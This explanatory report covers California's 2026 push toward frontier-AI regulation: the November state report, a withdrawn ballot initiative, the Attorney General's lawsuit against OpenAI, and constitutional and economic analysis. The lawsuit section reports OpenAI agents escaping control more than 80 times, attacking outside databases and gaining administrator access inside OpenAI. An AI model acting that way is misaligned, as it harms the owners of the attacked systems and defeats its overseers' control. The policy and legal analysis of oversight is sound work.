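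Politics probably also played a part. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and earlier that month a researcher had alarmed the public by resigning from Anthropic and warning that AI could kill everyone, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI.

### The November report: standards, verifiers and faster reports

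The Government Operations Agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. Four outside experts advised the agency: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford, and Jason Goldman, a former technology executive and White House official. The report is not binding, and most of its proposals would need new legislation.

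The most basic recommendation is that the state, rather than each company, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, based on national and international standards. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by promising less. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) states that the standards would apply to "all AI companies", but a news account of the report mentions only major developers of advanced models. The narrower scope seems more likely because the report deals only with catastrophic risk.

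Verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and apply them throughout training, development and release. The state would license these organizations and could revoke a license if the holder lost its independence or expertise. Developers would have to give the organizations enough access to the models, and the organizations would send regulators their unredacted findings. By contrast, SB 813 lets companies choose whether to be audited.

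The report also suggests that state officials could assign verifiers to companies. An auditor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning verifiers would reduce this pressure, though the state would need enough qualified organizations.

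Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the deadline for critical ones would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The change would therefore help only if developers also monitored their models well. METR has testified to Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

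Two recommendations would restore or strengthen parts of earlier bills. The first would extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025. The second would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 planned but left unfunded, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors.

The report does not cover discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The experts argued that once the state had credentialed auditors to test for catastrophic risk, it could more easily test for other harms.

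### Emergency shutdown and limits on AI that builds AI

Large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. They would also need an outsider to verify their plans for containing the models. If a company refused to act, the state could order an immediate shutdown, a power no California official has now.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, explains how an order would work. Suppose that in 2028 a verifier finds a model breaking into water utilities and the developer refuses to stop it. The state would go through these steps:

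1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model.
2. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would end the danger. If disconnecting the model from the internet were enough, they could not order a complete shutdown.
3. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime.
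4. Officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.
5. Cal OES would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

The most important feature of this design is that orders take effect immediately, because agents can do a great deal of damage before a court rules. But a mistaken order could also interrupt a service that millions of people use before a judge had looked at the evidence. The requirements for strong evidence and limited measures reduce that risk, although the remaining risk would depend largely on how quickly a court could hear the case.

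Even a well-designed power has practical limits. Officials can act only on what they know, and in July the state did not know about the attack until it was over. A developer also cannot switch off copies of a model that run on computers it does not control.

The report also proposes limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more powerful successor without human input. The state could cap the development and use of such systems, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The disclosure rule is more practical in the short term. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so before setting a cap, officials would need to decide how much automation counts as dangerous, and they have little data to base that decision on.

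### The abandoned ballot initiative

Some of these ideas had appeared a year earlier in a proposed ballot initiative, 25-0034. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, filed it on 1 December 2025. The amended version, *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed three members, the Attorney General two, and legislative leaders the other two.

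The initiative would have covered companies that did much of their AI work in California, met certain size tests and developed sufficiently capable systems. Until the commission defined that capability threshold, a system would have qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations in training, passed professional licensing exams in at least three fields such as law and medicine, or worked on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. The last two tests would have covered powerful models trained with little computing power, which SB 53 does not cover.

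| Subject | November 2026 report | Initiative 25-0034 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Catastrophic risk | Also job losses, threats to democracy and concentration of power |
| Source of safety standards | The state | The best practices that at least one covered company has already adopted |
| Grounds for an emergency order | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control | Substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, imminent loss of human control, or active evasion of required safety controls |
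| Length of an order | Until the danger passes | 14 days, with an extension of up to 60 days after a hearing |
| Court review | The developer can ask a judge to suspend the order | The developer can ask for a first hearing within 72 hours |
| AI that improves itself | The state could cap it | The company must give notice, and the commission could delay it in some cases |

The initiative's protections for companies against emergency orders were clearer than those described in published accounts of the November report. Its time limits would have forced the commission to justify a long shutdown. The commission's ordinary powers over new models were also limited. A company it had certified would have had to give only 14 days' notice before making its systems significantly more capable. The commission could have delayed an uncertified company for up to 180 days, but only if a certified competitor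 had already shown that better practices were feasible. If every company had been equally careless, the commission could have delayed them only by emergency order, whereas state standards would not depend on the best company's practices.

The penalties were much higher than SB 53's, which were capped at $1 million per violation. A company that defied an order could have owed up to 20 percent of its California revenue for the period of the violation, or $400 million on revenue of $2 billion. Executives risked personal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for willful misconduct, two to six years in prison. Private individuals and organizations could also have sued. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fees and penalties paid by the companies would generally cover this.

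Oldham needed 546,651 valid signatures to put the initiative on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The state allowed him to start collecting them in early February 2026, but he withdrew the initiative later that month. *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026) records that the state notified county election officials of the withdrawal on 26 February.

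Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had looked into his background, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at its main rival, Anthropic, and asked California's campaign ethics commission to investigate his connections to the technology industry. Oldham said that he and his stepsister were not close and that he had written the proposal himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had no part in the measure and opposed it. Oldham admitted that he had never planned a serious campaign and had wanted to draw attention to the issue, so he would probably have failed to collect the signatures even without OpenAI's intervention.

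### *People v. OpenAI*

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the day the state report came out. He relied on two general laws that predate AI.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate and was breaking its own internal policies. The claim relies on a principle like the one behind SB 53 and the 2003 privacy policy law, that a company must do what it has told the public it does. But an Unfair Competition Law claim can cover any public statement, including a blog post, whereas SB 53 penalizes only certain failures and false statements about catastrophic risk.

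The second claim is public nuisance, which allows the state to stop an activity that endangers the whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten any computer connected to the internet and force governments, businesses and individuals to pay for their own protection. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta's evidence extends well beyond Hugging Face. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that its agents attacked databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health records. He also alleges that, in another case, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas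 with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, and $250 million if it counted each of 100,000 misled customers. The court order that Bonta wants could matter more than either sum, because it could impose monitoring and testing rules that the Legislature has not yet passed, though only on OpenAI.

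OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a system to identify agents that depart from its instructions. He said it had cooperated with the Attorney General and would continue to.

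Other companies had similar incidents, which is a fair point against treating OpenAI as uniquely careless. It is a weaker defense to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own testing. The nuisance claim will probably be harder for the state to prove. OpenAI could argue that the attacks harmed particular organizations without endangering the public as a whole, and that it has since fixed the problem. Bonta partly answers that argument by citing more than 80 incidents, which suggests a continuing danger.

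### The next governor

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide what happens to most of the November recommendations. Becerra promised to work with legislators on early laws to provide "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", two of the report's main proposals. He had also supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign. CalMatters' account of his statement does not mention state standards, mandatory verifiers or limits on AI that builds AI.

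Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. He did not specifically endorse the shutdown power.

Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can then introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Wiener is taking over Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress and has promised to introduce a federal AI safety bill.

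## How far the Constitution lets a state go: from disclosure to shutdown orders

The advice Governor Newsom received in November 2026 would take California from requiring safety documents to ordering companies to switch off their models. No court is known to have ruled on SB 53 or on a state order to shut down a frontier model, so lawyers have to reason from cases about social media, pork, trucks, coal mines and nuclear plants.

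The table ranks the powers from least to most intrusive. "Settled" means binding precedent resolves the question, "likely" means courts have accepted similar powers over other industries, and "untested" means there is no close precedent.

| Power | Use in California | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing facts about a model | SB 53, AB 2013 | Likely lawful |
| Publishing opinions on contested subjects | AB 587, for social media | Settled in the Ninth Circuit that strict scrutiny applies |
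| Reporting incidents | SB 53 | Likely lawful if the reports are factual |
| Mandatory outside audits | SB 1119, for chatbots | Likely lawful |
| Auditors inside laboratories | Proposed | Likely lawful if a company can first ask a judge to review the demand |
| Binding safety standards | Proposed | Likely lawful for models offered in California, untested if two states' standards conflict |
| Emergency shutdown | Proposed | Settled that a state can act before a hearing in an emergency, untested for a service with users in every state |
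| Limits on AI development | Proposed | Untested |

### Publishing documents and *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The First Amendment limits compelled speech less strictly when the speech is commercial, which usually means that it proposes a sale. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures and needs little more than a reasonable purpose to do so. A company challenging a disclosure law therefore tries to show that the law requires it to state opinions.

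In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X successfully challenged the reporting requirements of AB 587 before the Ninth Circuit. The 2022 California law required social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year. The report had to state whether and how the company defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and what it did about them. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

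The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The appeals court reversed because the reports were not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive for writing them. The judges reasoned that a company's terms of service might be commercial speech, but its views on what counts as hate speech are not. When California called the law a transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" The law let a company without a policy report that it had none, but this did not change the court's decision.

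The judges applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. They suggested a narrower requirement, under which a company would disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of content without having to define them. They did not decide whether the state could require companies to post their terms of service or describe generally how they enforce them. In 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

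The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, but the Supreme Court might disagree with it. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, observed that the justices have increasingly signaled that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial. If the Court took that view, California would have an easier test to meet.

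Much of what SB 53 requires is safe under either approach, because a release date, a list of intended uses and a description of how a company secures its model weights are facts about a product. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, because people disagree about how likely AI is to cause mass deaths, and the state chose the categories of harm that companies must address. But a developer describes its own tests in its own words, and does not have to take sides in a political dispute as a social media company did under AB 587.

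SB 53 might also survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than helping people choose a website. The requirement to publish would be its weak point. SB 53 already has companies send some summaries to the state in confidence, and a challenger could argue that confidential reporting is a less restrictive way to protect the public. California could answer that outside researchers find problems that officials miss. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court suggested that a state could require reports on risks other than harmful content.

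### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The case most likely to clarify these questions is about AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

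xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that training data are valuable because competitors cannot see them. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in the Central District of California, refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The case continues. In May xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

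Several groups filed briefs supporting the state on 22 July. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* (2026) argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products, a notable position for an institute that mainly defends free speech. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said the court would probably rule before the end of 2026. Without an injunction, developers have to comply in the meantime.

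California has a better case on the speech claim than it had in *X Corp.* Whether a dataset contains copyrighted books is a matter of fact, even if the answer could lead to a lawsuit. But xAI can argue that anything related to copyright is now controversial, and *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts.

The Fifth Amendment claim rests on the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the federal government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The Court ruled that publishing the data could be a taking if officials had promised to keep them secret. It was not a taking if the company had submitted the data knowing that officials might publish them, because it had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

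States have less room than *Monsanto* suggests. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. The judges disagreed on the reasoning, and the ruling does not bind California's courts.

AB 2013 requires less disclosure than the tobacco law did, since a company can describe its data in general terms. CAIDP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The takings claim is strongest for older systems, because the law applies to systems released as far back as 2022, and the developers of those older systems gathered their data before the rule existed. SB 53 avoids most of the takings problem by letting companies redact trade secrets.

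### Incident reports and outside audits

The First Amendment applies even to reports that companies must send to officials, including those AB 587 required them to send to the Attorney General. Incident reports are safer from constitutional challenge because they record events, and companies have reported data breaches under similar laws for more than two decades. Corporations also cannot refuse to report by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court has long limited to individuals.

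SB 53's reporting duty is most vulnerable to constitutional challenge where it covers deceptive models. A developer must decide whether the deception shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk, and two careful engineers could disagree about that. A company facing a penalty could therefore argue that the law did not give fair notice. The 48-hour deadline proposed in November would strengthen that argument unless the state also defined the incidents more precisely.

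Another problem is that SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains and sets no territorial limit. If a Texas company that did no business in California lost control of a model in Texas, California would have trouble defending a demand for a report. A court would probably interpret the law as applying only to companies with a real connection to the state, which include nearly all of the current leading developers.

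Mandatory audits are also familiar. Public companies have had to hire outside accountants since the 1930s, and California already requires audits for cybersecurity and, under SB 1119, for chatbots used by children. An AI audit's legality depends mainly on who writes the standards and who sees the result. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A verifier that applies standards written by the state has no such power. Sending the audit only to regulators also avoids most of the speech questions that publishing it would raise.

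### Auditors inside the laboratories

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects offices as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing business turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the business. The warrant it required is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the inspector can show that the company was chosen under a neutral plan instead of presenting evidence of wrongdoing.

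Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of such businesses if the state has a substantial interest, surprise visits are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits when, where and how inspectors search.

AI developers probably do not fall under this exception today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court identified only four industries that do: liquor, guns, mining and vehicle junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although states had licensed and inspected them for generations. California has had a safety statute for frontier developers for less than a year. *Patel* also required that businesses be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it.

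California could not avoid these rules by sending private verifiers instead of officials. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal regulations. A verifier that entered a laboratory because state law required it, and sent its findings to the state, would probably count as the state's agent.

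A permanent presence also raises the question of whether the state has taken property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking. But it added that health and safety inspections generally are not takings, because a state can make access a condition of a permit if the condition is related to the risk and proportionate to it.

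California does not license frontier developers, so it cannot currently make on-site audits a condition of a permit. It could create a license, or require the audits of any developer that offers a frontier model in the state. Under either approach, a scheduled audit with written limits on scope and a quick route to a judge would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, but an open-ended right for auditors to go anywhere in a laboratory at any time would not.

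Auditors would also see unreleased models, security plans and perhaps model weights, which are worth far more to a competitor than a summary of training data. A trade secret keeps its legal protection when it is shown to an auditor who must keep it confidential. But under *Monsanto*, the state could owe compensation if it promised confidentiality and then published the material. The law would also need to bar auditors from using one client's secrets in their work for another, since a few verification organizations will probably serve several rivals.

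### Safety standards and the burden on other states

Because developers train one model for every state, opponents would call California's safety standards an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the farmers argued that three older cases about milk, liquor and beer prices barred state laws with out-of-state effects. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the laws in those cases were flawed because they were protectionist, designed to deprive out-of-state sellers of a price advantage. Rubenstein thinks this reasoning removes what could have been a formidable obstacle to state AI laws.

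In a footnote, the 2023 ruling left one territorial limit in place. It distinguished Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California, from the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Four justices had refused to enforce that law, which directly regulated securities sales wholly in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. AI companies are likely to use this distinction. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that some state AI laws may violate the constitutional ban on legislating for other states, which it traces to several clauses besides the commerce clause.

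The other route is the *Pike* test, under which a judge weighs the burden on interstate commerce against the local benefit. The test also asks whether the state could achieve its aim "with a lesser impact on interstate activities", as quoted by Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In the original case, Arizona required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, which would have forced a grower to build an in-state packing plant.

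Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) found it unclear how much of this test remains for laws that do not discriminate, though six of the nine justices in the pork case were willing to apply it to a noneconomic benefit.

AI safety laws may face stricter review than Proposition 12 did, because judges are more used to weighing economic costs against lives saved than against animal welfare. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers because the evidence showed little safety gain. California would need evidence that each of its standards reduces a real danger. The July 2026 attacks would help it justify containment rules.

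In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that states should not make these rules at all. He starts from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State barred a man from running a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. From this and later cases, Frazier concludes that a state may not close off a national market, regulate a subject that needs one national rule, or hinder an established federal project.

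Frazier's best example is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, while railroads elsewhere often ran more than 125 freight cars. Companies had to break up and reassemble trains, which cost them about $1 million a year. Congress had declined to set a limit, but the Supreme Court still struck down Arizona's, partly because the strictest state would otherwise have controlled railroads across the country. Frazier thinks New York's frontier law has the same flaw, and that SB 1047's shutdown and audit rules would have had a similar one.

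Frazier acknowledges that he is naming a doctrine that courts have not recognized as one. The pork ruling is also a serious obstacle to his argument. The justices wrote that the commerce clause rarely closes a whole field to the states, and only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods. They held that pigs, unlike trucks and trains, did not meet that condition.

Whether a frontier AI law is more like California's pork rules, which the Supreme Court upheld, or Arizona's limits on train length, which it struck down, depends on what the law regulates. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) explains that in the 1990s a court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Companies now can, and they already adapt their products to local laws. This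 is a good argument for allowing state chatbot laws, since a chatbot can treat a child in Fresno differently from one in Phoenix. It is less convincing for laws on training, because a developer cannot remake a model for each state.

A developer can usually meet the strictest state's training standard and offer the resulting model everywhere. Railroads could likewise have run short trains in every state, and the Supreme Court still struck down Arizona's limit on train length in 1945, but Arizona had little evidence that short trains were safer. The comparison would be much stronger if two states imposed incompatible rules, such as one requiring developers to keep detailed logs of users' conversations and another requiring them to delete those logs. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not conflict in this way.

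### A shutdown order that reaches every state

Suppose a San Francisco company earns $10 million a day from a model with 100 million American users, 12 million of them in California. Copies of the model start breaking into water utilities in California and Nevada, and the company refuses to stop them. California orders the company to shut down every copy for ten days, which costs it $100 million in revenue. If revenue per user is the same in every state, $88 million of that comes from outside California.

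The order does not discriminate, since the state would treat a company from Seattle the same way. The order would be unconstitutional if California used the power only against out-of-state companies, or spared its own companies in similar cases.

California can give orders to a company and managers within its borders, even if their servers are in Texas, but it would have more trouble with the Seattle company. It could stop that company from serving Californians. It could probably also order the company to end attacks on Californian utilities, because the Supreme Court has long let states punish out-of-state conduct intended to cause harm within their borders. An order to stop serving users in Ohio, whose copies of the model had not harmed California, would resemble the Illinois law in *MITE*.

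Then a judge would apply the *Pike* test. An $88 million loss to commerce elsewhere is small compared with the possible poisoning of a city's water. The judge would also ask whether a milder order would have been equally effective. The November proposals limit officials to the least restrictive effective measure, so an order that followed them would meet this part of the test.

The result depends on the facts. If the model had attacked only Nevada's utilities, the benefit to Californians would be slight, although the state could argue that the same model might attack them next. If the state had issued the order to punish a late safety report, a judge would probably find the burden clearly excessive. Limiting the order to Californian users would reduce the burden, but an agent running elsewhere could still attack Los Angeles.

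The order could also cut off federal agencies that use the model. States cannot directly regulate the federal government or single out its contractors for worse treatment, though contractors must generally obey ordinary state laws. If the president had used the Defense Production Act to make the company supply the model to the military, the company could not obey both governments, and the federal order would prevail. Exempting federal systems would avoid this conflict but could leave the most dangerous copies running.

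### Acting first and holding a hearing later

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. For more than a century, they have allowed the government to act before a hearing in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy poultry that city officials believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterward.

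The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld inspectors' power under a 1977 federal law to immediately stop a surface coal mine that posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court relied on the law's specific criteria for an emergency and on the owner's right to a prompt answer, within five days, to a request for temporary relief.

A state that suspends a license before holding a hearing must provide one promptly afterward. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but found the system unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt one afterward, so the suspension could have ended before anyone decided whether the trainer was at fault.

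A shutdown law would therefore be constitutionally safer with a fixed deadline for the first hearing, which published accounts of the November proposals do not include. A deadline of a few days would probably be enough, and the state should have to prove its case again to extend the order. Judges would also need access to technical experts, because a developer and a verifier may interpret the same logs differently.

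A company could also argue that a shutdown violates free speech, since people use its service to write and learn. The Supreme Court's decision in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) favors the state. New York had closed an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, and the justices saw no First Amendment problem because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A shutdown order based on hacking would be similar, but one based on what a model tells its users would face much stricter First Amendment review.

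In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a law that threatened to close a service with 170 million American users, on the ground that a foreign adversary could collect their data. But the justices deferred to Congress and the president on national security, and would be less likely to defer to a state.

### Limits on building more powerful AI

The cap on self-improving AI that the Governor of California proposed in November would restrict research before any product existed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a comparable step in 1976, when it temporarily stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. It allowed the work to resume in 1977 under additional safety rules. Local officials have therefore claimed such a power, but the episode did not lead to a constitutional ruling.

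California could regulate a laboratory within its borders under its ordinary power over dangerous work. The company could object that a cap on automation restricted speech, and that it was vague if the law did not define how much automation is too much. Courts have treated source code as protected speech in some cases but have not settled whether training a model is expression. A rule aimed at the danger of an experiment would be easier to defend than one that stopped researchers from publishing their results.

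California has almost no direct power over a laboratory in Texas. It could copy Proposition 12 and ban the sale in California of models built by a forbidden process. The pork ruling supports this method, but the benefit would be weaker because a sales ban would not protect Californians from a model that escaped from its Texas laboratory. California could still object on moral grounds to how the company built the model, but the justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh such an objection.

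*Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce and speech than older industries were. The argument is strongest against state limits on AI development, because one state's cap could determine what AI the whole country gets. But it does not show that the Constitution forbids such a cap, and it would be more persuasive to Congress than to a court.

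### Nuclear plants, car emissions and the absence of an AI statute

Preemption requires a federal law, and the Justice Department's AI task force cannot make one. In two older industries, states have kept some authority even after Congress legislated.

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear safety to the federal government. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not ban nuclear plants because of the danger of radiation. But states had long decided whether they needed new power plants and what those plants should cost, and California said that unsolved waste problems could make reactors unreliable and expensive. The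 Court accepted that explanation without looking for a hidden motive and upheld the law.

The ruling's limit on states came from the Atomic Energy Act. No comparable AI statute exists, so California can openly give safety as its reason for regulating frontier models. If Congress took over AI safety, the nuclear case suggests that the state could still act on other grounds, such as consumer protection or the electricity that data centers use. A court might be more skeptical of an economic reason for a shutdown order, whose only obvious purpose is safety.

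Congress lets California set its own car emissions standards through a waiver system. It created the system in 1967 for California alone, which had already begun regulating car emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific defects, such as the state having no compelling need for its standards. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

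A federal AI law could use the same design, with a national standard and one stricter version that any state could choose. This would address the companies' complaint about 50 sets of state rules and still let a state respond to new dangers. But a waiver depends on continued federal support. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. California sued the same day. The state's current power over AI is more secure because it does not need federal permission.

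Congress could still take this power away from the states, though perhaps not by simply forbidding them to act. Rubenstein argues that the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 was almost certainly unconstitutional, citing *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting. That law gave orders to states without regulating private conduct, which the Tenth Amendment does not allow.

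Supporters of preemption can point to the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating fares. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court approved of that law because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices. Congress could probably do the same for AI by giving developers a right to train and sell models under federal conditions, and even fairly light conditions might be enough.

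## What regulation has cost California's economy: forecasts and outcomes

Even a law that the courts uphold may cost more than it is worth. Since 2018, opponents of California's technology laws have predicted that the laws would burden businesses, slow innovation or push companies out of the state. For its privacy rules, the state paid economists to estimate the costs, and the economists published their methods. Opponents of frontier AI regulation mostly gave warnings without figures.

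### The $55 billion estimate for the 2018 privacy act

California requires an economic assessment of any regulation likely to have an impact of more than $50 million a year. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, assessed the Attorney General's regulations under the 2018 privacy act (the CCPA). They estimated that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance, or 1.8 percent of the state's 2018 output. Nearly all of this spending would result from the act itself. The regulations would add between $467 million and $16.5 billion over the following decade, depending on how many businesses had to comply.

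The economists called the $55 billion a "back of the envelope" figure. They started from a survey in which the privacy company TrustArc had asked businesses with at least 500 employees what they expected to spend. They then assumed that 75 percent of all California businesses would have to comply, and gave each one a cost according to its size:

| Employees | Assumed initial cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $50,000 |
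| 20 to 100 | $100,000 |
| 100 to 500 | $450,000 |
| More than 500 | $2 million |

Nearly 99 percent of California businesses have fewer than 500 employees, so the survey left out almost all the businesses in the calculation. The economists acknowledged that they might be overestimating the cost for small businesses and described the total as an upper bound.

The total also depends on the 75 percent assumption, since halving that share would halve the cost. A high share was defensible in 2019 because the act originally counted devices as well as people. A website that collected data from 137 new devices a day would reach the 50,000 threshold within a year. But in 2024, economists working for the state's privacy agency expected just over 52,000 businesses to send the agency compliance documents. If only those businesses had paid for initial compliance, they would have had to spend an average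 of more than $1 million each to reach $55 billion. Only 19 percent of the large companies in the TrustArc survey expected to spend that much. The comparison is imperfect because Proposition 24 had exempted some smaller businesses by 2024, but it suggests that the real cost was well below the estimate. The state is not known to have measured the real cost.

Critics of the act treated the upper bound as a forecast or as too low. TechNet, a technology trade association, said the study showed that the act could significantly harm the state's economy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that actual costs would exceed the estimates and that the benefits fell far short of the costs.

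The benefits are harder to estimate. Roland-Holst and colleagues valued the personal information used for advertising in California at more than $12 billion a year, but that is its value to advertisers. Consumers gain from the act only if they use their rights, and few have done so.

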